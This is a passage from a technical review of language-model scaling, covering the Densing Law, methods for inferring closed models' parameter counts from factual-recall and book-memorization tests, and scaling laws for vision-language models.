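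Inflation speeds up the apparent growth in density only if it is larger in newer models, because a constant amount would raise every model's density without creating a trend. Results from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that newer models did get more practice on test-like tasks, and they found the same problem on BIG-Bench Hard and the hardest MATH problems. This practice therefore probably makes the measured doubling time too short, though nobody has recalculated density after giving all the models the same practice.

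Xiao and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tested only base models, because instruction data may resemble the benchmarks. But they acknowledge that many developers now include such data in the initial training, and leave the problem to future work with new test sets. The 56 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared were also base models, so testing only base models doesn't remove the problem.

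Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate also depends on the benchmarks. Their five benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, whereas Li found no improvement over time in the recall of obscure facts per parameter. The method may not work at all on some tasks, because it requires scores that always rise with size. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on a security benchmark peaked at a middle size, so one score can correspond to two sizes. That peak is uncertain, because the evidence comes from only twelve models.

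Benjamin and Lawrence criticise the Densing Law for its tiny reference models, lack of controls and statistical choices, but only in footnotes and without detailed analysis. They also ask whether developers have simply trained small models with more and more compute. Judging by the Hoffmann formula, this probably explains much of the rise in density. The trend rises about 18-fold in the 14 months between Llama-1 and Llama 3, and the fivefold gain from extra text would account for a little over half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Xiao and colleagues largely agree, attributing the rise mainly to more and better training data.

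Density therefore reasonably summarizes how much more developers now get from each parameter on popular benchmarks, but it doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training budgets. Extending the trend far would also be unwise. At one doubling every 3.5 months, a model with about 8 million parameters would match Llama-1 65B by December 2026. That is close to the size of the smallest reference model, and most of the reference models scored no better than guessing. Density also ignores reasoning tokens. As lengthy reasoning becomes more common, Xiao and colleagues suggest basing the measure on the compute a model uses to answer instead of its parameter count.

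### How release date distorts a pooled plot

When a pooled plot ignores release date, some of the newer models' lead is counted as an effect of size. Suppose that accuracy rises 10 points per tenfold increase in size within each of two families, and that the newer family beats the older one by a fixed number of points at every size. Each family has two models. In the first case, the older family has 1B and 10B models and the newer one has 10B and 100B models. In the second case, the sizes are swapped. The table shows the slope of a single line fitted to all four models, in points per tenfold increase in size.

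| Newer family's lead | Newer family is larger | Newer family is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 7 points | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| 19 points | 19.5 | 0.5 |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, at equal compute, newer models lead older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A 19-point lead makes size appear to matter about twice as much as it really does if the newer family is larger, and hardly at all if the newer family is smaller. The lead could be bigger at equal size, because newer models have usually been trained on more text.

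Both situations occur in practice. The largest open models, such as Kimi K3, are also among the newest, so including them makes a plot steeper. A plot that compares recent small models with large ones from a few years ago will be too flat. On EuraGovExam, the two LLaVA-1.5 models date from 2023 and have at most 13B parameters, so their age may be one reason the pooled slope was steeper than the slope within families.

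Adding release date to the regression can separate the effect of size from the effect of date, but only if the data include old and new models of similar size. If every large model is new and every small one is old, a strong effect of size and a strong effect of date would explain the scores equally well.

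## Can a model's size be inferred from its score?

Researchers can infer a model's size from its score only roughly, and their best results come from tests of factual recall. For open models, whose sizes are public, estimates from the leading test are usually within a factor of two of the true size. Estimates for the largest closed models are much less reliable. For example, the same set of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produces estimates from about 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion parameters, depending on how the researcher counts wrong answers.

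### Why recall should follow size more closely than reasoning

A model that has learned long division can apply the method to any pair of numbers, so the same parameters help with an unlimited number of questions. But a model can't work out from general knowledge when a particular museum opened, so it has to store the year. Li calls such obscure facts incompressible. Better training can make a small model much better at reasoning, but it can't make the model hold more facts than its parameters have room for.

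Specifying a founding year from about 500 possible years takes about 9 bits, because 2^9 is 512. Li cites two experimental estimates of how much a language model can store, about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, a 1B model could hold 220 to 400 million founding years if it stored nothing else. Benjamin and Lawrence note that the lower estimate drops to 1.4 bits for mixture-of-experts models, so the capacity of a given model is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

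This limit alone can't give a model's size. At 9 bits each, the 1,400 questions in Li's test would need only 12,600 bits, which about 6,300 parameters could hold. The score is informative only if the questions are a fair sample of everything the model has stored. The capacity argument suggests that recall should rise with size, but the size estimates come from comparing a closed model's score with those of open models.

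Li compared his test with four standard benchmarks, using scores that developers had published for their open models. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. The last column shows how fast scores rose over time among models of the same size.

| Benchmark | Models | R² with log size | R² of Li's test, same models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
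|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

GPQA Diamond, the benchmark that depends most on reasoning, has the scores that follow size least closely and rise fastest over time at a given size. At 2 points a month, a model released this year would score 24 points higher than a model of the same size released last year, so a line fitted to last year's models would greatly overestimate the new model's size. Part of the gap in R² may arise because developers run these benchmarks in different ways, while Li ran his own test the same way on every model. The SimpleQA result is also based on only ten models.

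### How the test works

Incompressible Knowledge Probes has seven tiers of 200 questions each, from famous facts to very obscure ones. One of the easiest questions asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks what body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, nearly all of them for the easier tiers, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Another 557 come from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten.

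Li sorted the questions using six reference models, which he calls landmarks. They range from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1T parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model from Google. For example, a question goes into tier 3 if the third landmark (Qwen3 32B) answers it correctly and the second (Qwen2.5 7B) does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer. If a smaller landmark was right and a larger one wrong, Li took this as a sign that the question was ambiguous and dropped it, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

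In the original version, from April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Naming a researcher's field without supporting detail scored 0.5. The overall score was the plain average of the seven tier scores.

### From a score to a size

The revised version of the paper fits this line to 93 open models:

A = 24.2 + 15.9 log10(N)

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li runs the line backwards:

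N = 10^((A − 24.2) / 15.9)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 24.2 and dividing by 15.9 gives 3.67, and 10^3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4.7T parameters. Because the score is in the exponent, one extra point multiplies the estimated size by 1.16, and ten extra points multiply it by 4.3.

The slope matters even more for a model far from the middle of the data. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the points, here roughly 50B parameters and 51%. The table shows the effect of changing the slope while keeping the line through that point.

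| Slope (points per tenfold) | Size of a model scoring 56% | Size of a model scoring 82.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 110B | 8.7T |
| 15.9 | 100B | 4.7T |
| 18 | 92B | 2.8T |
| 20 | 87B | 1.9T |

Raising the slope from 14 to 20 barely changes the estimate for the first model, which is close to the average, but cuts the estimate for the second to less than a quarter of its previous value.

With 93 models and an R² of 0.91, chance alone leaves the slope uncertain by about 1 point either way, which would put GPT-5.5 between about 3.6T and 6.4T parameters. Li predicts score from size and then inverts the line to estimate size. Predicting size directly from score is just as defensible and would give about 3.1T instead of 4.7T. Choices about scoring can change the estimate more than either the uncertainty in the slope or the direction of the fit.

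### The April estimates and what went wrong

The April version reported an R² of 0.917 on 89 open models, with a slope of 14.7 points per tenfold increase in size. It estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7T parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3T, with 90% intervals from one-third to three times each estimate. These figures circulated widely on Twitter.

In May, Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the analysis and found that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, despite a statement in the paper that it did not. Small models gain most from this because they tend to guess rather than decline to answer. In the revised data, for example, Gemma 3 4B gets 3% of the tier 6 questions right and 91% wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its tier score would be −88%, but the code raises it to zero.

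Without the floor, the average score fell from about 5% to −39% for models under 1B, but only from 57% to 51% for models above 500B. The line therefore became about twice as steep, at roughly 28 points per tenfold increase in size, which lowers the size estimates for high-scoring models. R² fell to 0.815.

Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. One question was which country Cape Simpson is in. The answer key had "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. About a quarter of the questions on computer scientists used a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers. The key also gave Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, although his most-cited work is on databases.

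After they removed the floor and the flagged questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5T, and the 90% interval widened to a factor of 5.7 either way (about 0.26T to 8.3T). They take the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices to estimate the size of frontier models, though they consider the basic idea sound. They don't present 1.5T as the true size.

### The revised version

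Li accepted both criticisms. The revised paper removes 89 questions under a stricter definition of a name clash and drops the penalty for wrong answers, which now score zero, as refusals do. Tier scores can no longer be negative, so the floor has no effect. The new R² is 0.910. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 either way, which puts GPT-5.5 between 1.5T and 15.1T parameters.

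The revised paper also shows how much the scoring rule matters. Every row below uses the same answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² | Slope | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no effect | 0.910 | 15.9 | 4.7T |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.936 | 16.7 | 4.1T |
| 0.25 | no | 0.931 | 19.3 | 3.0T |
| 1 | yes | 0.934 | 16.5 | 4.9T |
| 1 | no | 0.830 | 29.5 | 1.5T |
| 2 | no | 0.723 | 43.2 | 0.97T |

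R² isn't enough to choose a rule. The two versions with a penalty of 0.25 fit the open models almost equally well, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by more than a trillion parameters. Li chose no penalty because that leaves nothing to adjust. This is a sensible safeguard against tuning, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

The fourth row uses the April rule, a penalty of 1 with a floor, and gives about half the April estimate. Dropping the penalty therefore explains almost none of the fall from 9.7T to 4.7T. Removing the ambiguous questions doesn't explain it either, since Li found that removing them changed estimates for individual frontier models by less than 5%. The cause is probably a change in which open models he included or in how their answers were graded.

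### When a model knows more than its score suggests

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that declines to answer gives up points it might have won by guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% of them and scored 51.1%. On the fitted line, that gap corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size, though it may come from the refusals instead. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

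A penalty has the opposite effect. With no penalty, GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, is estimated at 2.2T parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538B. With a penalty of 1, both are estimated at 1.2T. With a penalty of 2, Claude's estimate is slightly larger.

Letting a model reason before answering can change its estimated size severalfold. The fitted line gives Claude Opus 4.1 about 100B parameters with reasoning off and 847B with it on. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6T parameters, but its estimates are 181B without reasoning and 2.2T with it. For closed models, Li's main table reports whichever version scored higher.

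The stated interval also leaves out some of the largest errors, because Li excluded open models that refused an extreme number of questions or that later training had damaged. When he studied changes over time, he used 100 open models instead of 93, and R² was 0.815. In the refit by Benjamin and Lawrence, an R² of 0.815 corresponded to an interval of 5.7-fold either way, so including the outliers would probably widen the interval to about sixfold. Nobody outside the company that built a closed model can tell whether it is an outlier, so the wider interval is safer to use.

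Size estimates can be far too low or far too high. Hermes 3 has 405B parameters but is estimated at 22B. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284B parameters but is estimated at 1.5T, so its true size is well outside the 90% interval.

Li had very few open models with which to fit the upper end of the line. The largest were DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6T parameters, and the Kimi K2 models, at about 1T, so any estimate above 1.6T is an extrapolation. Kimi K3 (2.8T) and Qwen3.8 (2.4T) can now be used to check the line at the sizes the leading closed models supposedly have.

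### What the sorting of questions builds in

A deeper problem is that Li chose and sorted the questions according to whether larger models could answer them. Suppose all six landmarks answered every question by tossing a coin, so that none knew more than any other. The sorting rule would still keep only the questions that every landmark above a certain size happened to get right and every smaller one got wrong. The smallest landmark would then be right only in tier 1, the next in tiers 1 and 2, and so on, so their scores would have to be 1/7, 2/7, 3/7 and upwards.

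The table compares these forced scores with the actual ones from the revised paper. Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 235B and Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering.

| Landmark | Size | Score forced by the sorting | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5B | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6B | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | 43% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 57% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 86% | 86% |

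A line fitted to the forced scores of the five open landmarks has a slope of 17.4 points per tenfold increase in size and an R² of 0.99, even though the models' answers in this example are coin tosses. Li found a slope of 15.9 across all 93 models.

Larger models do recall more of these facts, so the relationship is not entirely an artefact of the sorting. Scores also rise with size among the open models that weren't used in the sorting. If every model answered by coin toss, those models would score about 50% at any size.

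The sorting has more influence on the shape of the line. It places the landmarks' points on a nearly straight line, and a typical model's point will be close to them if the model knows about as much as a landmark of the same size. Adding a landmark between 32B and 235B would add a tier and make the line steeper in that range. The straightness and slope therefore depend heavily on the choice of landmarks and the equal weight of the tiers. Dropping questions that a larger landmark got wrong and a smaller one got right probably also raises R², because it removes cases where training data mattered more than size.

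The sorting also affects the estimates for the largest closed models. GPT-5.5 scores 8.4 points higher than Kimi K2.5, and about 6.6 of those points come from tier 6, which consists of questions that Gemini got right and Kimi got wrong when Li sorted them. Selecting questions this way therefore widens the gap between the 1T landmark and the closed models above it.

Li recognises some of this circularity. He gives no headline estimates for the Gemini 3 models, and R² is still 0.907 when he leaves out each open model in turn, including the landmarks. Benjamin and Lawrence found a slope of about 15 points in every reasonable subset of models they tried, such as those above 10B or below 100B. These checks change which models are in the fit but keep the questions that were sorted using the landmarks, so they can't show how much of the slope comes from the sorting.

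A stronger check would draw facts at random from a database, without using any model to select them. SimpleQA comes closer to this because Li's landmarks weren't used to choose its questions. Its R² of 0.90 suggests that the link between size and recall is real, but doesn't support the particular slope used to estimate model sizes.

### Total or active parameters

If a mixture-of-experts model stores facts across all its experts, recall should depend on its total size, even though it uses only a few experts for each token. Across 41 such models, Li found an R² of 0.67 with total parameters and 0.41 with active parameters.

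Benjamin and Lawrence point out that part of that gap is an artefact of the narrow range of sizes, since most of the models have between 10B and 40B active parameters, which lowers R². When they instead compared errors in estimated size, using the April data, the typical error for active parameters was only about 13% larger, at 1.69-fold compared with 1.49-fold.

Comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense ones gives better evidence. DeepSeek V3, with 671B total parameters and 37B active, scored 68.8%. The line for dense models predicts 67% for a 671B model and 48% for a 37B model. In general, a mixture-of-experts model scores about 20 points higher than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but only 2 to 4 points higher than one with the same total. Few dense models above 130B are available for comparison, but their scarcity could not explain a gap as large as 20 points.

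Total size is therefore the right count for recall, but not necessarily for other tasks. In the study of software agents described earlier, active size put the two models in the expected order.

### Has recall per parameter improved?

Li also tested whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. He fitted scores for 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to both log size and release date. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If recall followed the Densing Law, with the effective size of models doubling every 3.5 months, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

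The data clearly rule out growth that fast, but not slower growth. In this fit, the score rises by about 4.3 points with each doubling of model size, so the top of the interval corresponds to effective size doubling about every 13 months. Leaving out the six models below 1B raises the estimate to 0.20 points a month, which is close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). The April version found a slight decline instead.

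Benjamin and Lawrence tested this result by allowing for differences between developers and between families, removing the reasoning versions, leaving out the open landmarks, and scoring with and without the floor. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every test. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover the recall of obscure facts. The two findings are compatible if developers have become much better at teaching small models to reason but have found no comparable way to make them store more facts.

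### Inferring size from memorised books

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tried to avoid obscure facts, answer keys and penalties by testing models on 37 texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*. The model receives a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and has to give the next word. Nikolić sampled 100 positions for each text and fragment length, and prompted the model in five different ways at each one. A position counted as correct if any of the five replies was right.

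Each model ends up with 444 accuracy figures, half of which subtract its accuracy on four little-known texts to allow for general skill at predicting words. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then combines these figures into the single index, z, that best separates the models. On 19 dense open models from 8B to 405B, size followed

N = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

with an R² of 0.95 between z and the logarithm of size. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two. That is better than Li's record, but on fewer and more uniform models, with no mixture-of-experts models and none below 8B.

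The method works less well on mixture-of-experts models. The formula puts Qwen3 235B-A22B at 90B, between its active and total sizes, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro at 198B, although it has 1T parameters. Nikolić therefore reports only a lower bound for such a model. The bound is half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model it clearly beats, whichever is higher.

Nikolić reports that the bound held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, but one case is doubtful. The bound for WizardLM-2 8x22B is 151B, which is below the 176B (8 times 22B) that Nikolić gives as the model's size. However, the model is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, whose experts share some parameters, and Li lists Mixtral at 141B, so by that count the bound is too high. For the other 15 models, the bounds range from 11% to 60% of the true size.

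The two methods often disagree about closed models. The table gives Li's revised estimates with reasoning off, two of them calculated from his published scores, alongside Nikolić's results.

| Model | Li's estimate | Nikolić's formula | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2T | 122B | 111B |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1T | 163B | 111B |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500B | 21B | 12B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3T | 866B | 433B |
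| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28B | 99B | 49B |

A lower bound of 111B doesn't contradict an estimate of 2.2T, but the order of the models is harder to reconcile. GPT-4.1 is larger than Claude Opus 4.6 according to Li's line, but about one-seventh its size according to Nikolić's formula. Li's estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 is below Nikolić's lower bound, perhaps because the model often refuses to answer obscure questions.

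Differences in training could explain much of this. As Nikolić acknowledges, training a model not to reproduce well-known books would make it look smaller. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111B, but so do Llama 4 Maverick, with 400B parameters, and MiMo-V2-Pro, with 1T. The shared bound is therefore not enough to support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI has kept its models at about the same size and improved them in other ways.

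## What changes when the model also has to see?

A vision-language model's accuracy depends on the size of its vision encoder, the size of its language model and the number of tokens it uses to represent an image. A plot of accuracy against parameter count leaves out the number of tokens, which can change one model's score by more than 40 points on questions about small details. Studies that measure both parameter count and token count find that accuracy usually rises with the size of the language model, but the gain depends on the task, the model series and how much of the image's detail reaches the model.

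### From pixels to tokens

The vision encoder divides an image into square patches and converts each one into a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-VL, a patch is 14 pixels wide, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). The model merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, so a token covers 28 × 28 pixels. A 512 × 512 pixel image becomes about 330 tokens, and a 1024 × 1024 pixel image becomes about 1,340.

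The InternVL models cut an image into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain that the encoder produces 1,024 patch tokens per tile, which the model compresses to 256. That is again one token per 28 × 28 pixels, but the model first resizes the image to fill a grid of tiles. It chooses the grid mainly by the image's shape, so with a limit of 12 tiles, a 4:3 photo gets a four-by-three grid whether it is 224 or 2,048 pixels wide. The model adds a small copy of the whole image as an extra tile, so both versions take 3,328 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL would use 48 tokens for the small version and about 4,000 for the large one.

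A higher-resolution image usually produces the same number of tokens in an InternVL model, with more detail in each, but produces more tokens in a Qwen model.

More tokens also mean more computation. The language model performs about 2 × N operations per token, so when the question is short, doubling the visual tokens adds nearly as much computation as doubling the size of the language model. Developers try to use fewer tokens where an image has little detail. Wang and colleagues report that a variant of InternVL3.5 that compresses simple tiles to 64 tokens uses half as many tokens overall with almost no loss of accuracy.

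### Which parameters to count

The parameter count in a vision-language model's name usually includes both the vision encoder and the language model. The table breaks down this count for five InternVL3.5 models.

| Model | Vision encoder | Language model | Total | Encoder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.3B | 0.8B | 1.1B | 27% |
| 8B | 0.3B | 8.2B | 8.5B | 4% |
| 14B | 0.3B | 14.8B | 15.1B | 2% |
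| 38B | 5.5B | 32.8B | 38.4B | 14% |
| 241B-A28B | 5.5B | 235.1B | 240.7B | 2% |

From the 1B to the 38B model, the choice of parameter count changes the slope by less than 5%, but it matters more for a single step between sizes. If accuracy rose 5 points from the 14B to the 38B model, the slope per tenfold increase in parameters would be about 12 points counting the whole model, 14 counting only the language model and 4 counting only the encoder. The scores alone can't show which part produced the gain. According to *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), InternVL's developers distilled the small encoder from the large one, so the two aren't independent designs either.

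Gemma 3 offers a cleaner comparison because, as Saxena and colleagues report, all three of its models share one frozen encoder of about 0.4B parameters. Its gains on visual benchmarks were at least as steep as those of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, so a model family can improve with size without a larger encoder.

### The language model does part of the seeing

Experiments that change one part of a vision-language model at a time don't support a neat division in which the encoder determines how well the model sees and the language model determines how well it reasons.

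In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) trained models with the same type of encoder and the same data, but with Qwen3 language models of 8B, 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B parameters. Replacing the 8B language model with the 0.6B one reduced performance by 48% on locating objects in an image and by 38% on a test of judging which images look alike. Performance fell much less on science questions and general questions about images. The largest drops were generally on tasks that a model could not do without the image.

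Endo and Yeung-Levy then split the work between two models. The first extracted the details relevant to the question from the image as text, and the second answered using only that text. Shrinking the language model inside the first from 8B to 0.6B lowered scores by 15 points on tasks similar to its training data and by 7 points on a new benchmark. Shrinking the second model, which did the reasoning, lowered scores by about as much. They suspect that a small language model can't learn all the ways of extracting information that the training tasks require.

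Changing the encoder has more specific effects. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders attached to the same language model. On a document-reading test, resolution mattered much more than encoder size. The large ViT-G encoder scored 15.9 with images 256 pixels wide and 24.6 with images 384 pixels wide, while the smaller ViT-L scored 25.1 at 512 pixels. The average over 11 benchmarks was almost the same for all three setups, between 53.9 and 54.5.

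### Reading tables with two models

In *TALENT*, where a vision-language model transcribes a table and a separate language model answers from the text, the full fitted formula is

A = 73.01 + 0.84 log(S_V) + 2.66 log(S_L)

where S_V is the size of the vision-language model and S_L the size of the language model, both in billions of parameters. It rests on just nine scores, one for each pairing of three sizes:

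| Vision-language model | 3B language model | 7B language model | 32B language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 74.73% | 81.13% | 83.73% |
| 7B | 76.53% | 80.67% | 83.25% |
| 32B | 79.60% | 81.95% | 83.80% |

Refitting all nine scores shows that the logarithms are natural, because no other base reproduces all three published coefficients. The slopes are therefore about 6.1 points per tenfold increase in model size for the language models and 1.9 points for the vision-language models.

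These slopes are imprecise because the fit estimates three numbers from nine scores. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 3 to 9 points for the language model and from −1 to 5 for the vision-language model. The difference between the slopes is borderline significant (p = 0.05), so the ratio of three is only a rough estimate.

The formula also doesn't show that enlarging the vision-language model helps less when the language model is larger. Going from a 3B to a 32B vision-language model adds 4.9 points with a 3B language model, 0.8 with a 7B one and 0.1 with a 32B one. The coefficient of 0.84 averages over these gains. Apparently, either a strong language model can make up for a poor description of the table, or accuracy is close to the most that this system can reach.

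The two coefficients measure the value of a larger language model at two stages, copying out the table and answering the question. They don't compare vision with language, because the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL have the same encoder design and differ mainly in their language models. Copying clear printed text is a fairly easy visual task, which may be why the size of the vision-language model mattered less here than in the experiments by Endo and Yeung-Levy. With both models at 3B, doubling the width and height of the images raised accuracy by 1.7 points, about as much as replacing the 3B vision-language model with the 7B one.

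### The Separable Law

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of model size and visual tokens together. It tested 26 models from five series: InternVL2.5, InternVL3, InternVL3.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. The four benchmarks (HR-Bench, MME-RealWorld, TreeBench and V* Bench) use high-resolution images, and many of their questions are about small details. The researchers resized every image to six widths or heights from 224 to 2,048 pixels, plus 4,096 on HR-Bench, and asked for a one-letter answer without reasoning. This gave 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size, which they call cells.

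They described the results with a formula they named the Separable Law:

L = e + A/N^a + B/R^b

- L is the error, the share of questions answered incorrectly.
- N is the number of parameters in the language model, without the encoder.
- R is the average number of visual tokens that reach the language model.
- A/N^a is the part of the error that shrinks as the language model grows. A sets how large this part is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks.
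- B/R^b is the corresponding part for visual tokens.
- e is the floor, the error that would remain if N and R grew without limit.

For Qwen3-VL on HR-Bench, for example, the fitted formula gives an error of 38% for a model with 6.6B language parameters and 1,135 visual tokens. About 3.6 points of this come from the model-size term, 34.3 from the token term and 0.1 from the floor. A language model ten times larger would reduce the error by about 3 points, while ten times as many visual tokens would reduce it by about 11.

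The law has the same form as the Hoffmann formula for training loss, with visual tokens in place of training tokens. Its pooled R² is 0.898, but Zhao and colleagues fitted five parameters to each of 20 pairs of model series and benchmark, or 100 parameters for 650 cells. Predicting model sizes left out of the fit is a stricter test. On that test, the law's typical error was about 4.5 points for language models between the smallest and largest in a series.

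*Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (Li, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier law that multiplied the effects of model size and visual token count instead of adding them. The team trained models with language backbones from 0.5B to 7B and compressed each image from 576 tokens to as few as one. On visual reasoning tasks, the exponents were 0.077 for size and 0.015 for tokens, so a tenfold increase in size leaves 84% of the reducible error, while the same increase in tokens leaves 97%. On tasks that involve reading text, the number of tokens mattered more than size.

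The practical difference between the laws is how the effects of model size and token count combine. If the effects add, a larger language model reduces error by the same number of points at any token count. If they multiply, it removes the same fraction of the reducible error, which is fewer points when there are many tokens.

Zhao and colleagues compared the Separable Law with four alternatives, using the same exponents for all 20 pairs. Multiplying the effects instead of adding them raised the total squared error by 53%, and two other ways of combining them raised it by 57% and 74%. Including an interaction term in the Separable Law lowered the squared error by 3%, too little to justify the 21 extra parameters. The advantage over multiplication shrinks to 15% if each pair has its own exponents, though the Separable Law still fits better in 19 of the 20 pairs. Adding the effects is the best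 of the forms tested, but the data don't rule out some interaction.

### Do the families agree on the effect of size?

The median size exponent is 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for the Qwen models. A language model ten times larger therefore leaves about 65% of the size-dependent error in InternVL (10^−0.19) and 26% in Qwen (10^−0.59). This is a large difference, although Zhao and colleagues write that the two families "agree on capacity". They mean that the size exponents differ much less than the token exponents, which is correct, since the median token exponents are 4.66 and 0.17.

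The Qwen median also leaves out three of the eight fits, in which the exponent ran up to the highest value allowed. Including them raises it to 0.78, which leaves 17%. The individual series overlap:

| Series | Median size exponent | Size-dependent error left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 0.10 | 79% |
| InternVL3 | 0.19 | 65% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.44 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.26 | 55% |
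| Qwen3-VL | 0.76 | 17% |

InternVL3.5 has a higher exponent than Qwen2.5-VL, so the difference does not correspond neatly to model family. The estimates are also very uncertain. For Qwen2.5-VL on TreeBench, the 95% interval covers the whole search range, from 0.05 to 10.

The data barely justify different exponents. Using the same two exponents for all 20 combinations of series and benchmark lowers R² only from 0.898 to about 0.886. The criterion that Zhao and colleagues used against the rival formulas penalises extra parameters, and it clearly favours the version with shared exponents, although the two versions treat the floor slightly differently. The families may therefore agree, but mainly in the sense that these measurements don't distinguish them.

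An exponent alone doesn't show how much accuracy a larger model gains, either. On HR-Bench, the fitted exponents are 0.149 for InternVL2.5 and 0.756 for Qwen3-VL, yet going from 1B to 10B adds about 12 points in both. From 10B to 100B, a range beyond the models tested, the formula predicts another 8 points for InternVL2.5 but only 2 for Qwen3-VL. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of size is nearly a straight line when the exponent is small, and it flattens sooner as the exponent grows.

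### Why the token exponents differ so much

The gap between the token exponents mostly reflects how the two families process images. Increasing image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels multiplied the Qwen models' token counts by 34 to 88, but left InternVL's number of tiles unchanged for about 70% of questions. InternVL's accuracy still rose because the images were sharper, and the formula could fit this rise only by giving enormous weight to tiny changes in the token count. In nine of the twelve InternVL fits, the token exponent reached the limit of 10.

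Zhao and colleagues checked this on V* Bench by replacing the number of tokens with the number of pixels of real detail that reach the model. R² for the three InternVL series rose from 0.51–0.59 to 0.94–0.96, so the token count was the wrong measure of how much visual detail reached these models.

A more direct experiment kept the model and the original images fixed and varied only the number of tokens. On V* Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 42 points between the fewest and the most tokens, and InternVL3.5-8B gained 30, from 53% to 84%. On images blurred by shrinking them to 224 pixels and enlarging them again, InternVL gained only 7 points, so the benefit of extra tokens depends on how much detail the image contains.

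Image settings alone can put two runs of the same 8B model further apart on a plot than most models of different sizes. A smaller model can also be the better choice for a given amount of computation. On V* Bench, InternVL2.5-8B with images 2,048 pixels across beat the 26B model with images 512 pixels across by 11.5 points. The law can help with such decisions. When Zhao and colleagues used it to choose among combinations of model and image size left out of the fit, its choices were on average 0.8 points worse than the best one within the computation limit. Simple rules, such as always taking the most tokens, were 4 to 8 points worse.

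### Questions that stay wrong

Average error hides large differences between questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each question through all the model sizes and image sizes in a series, which gave 19,890 cases. Average accuracy was above 90% in 20.0% of the cases, so those questions were easy. It was between 20% and 90% in 49.4%, and these questions accounted for most of the gains from scale. It was below 20% in the remaining 30.7%.

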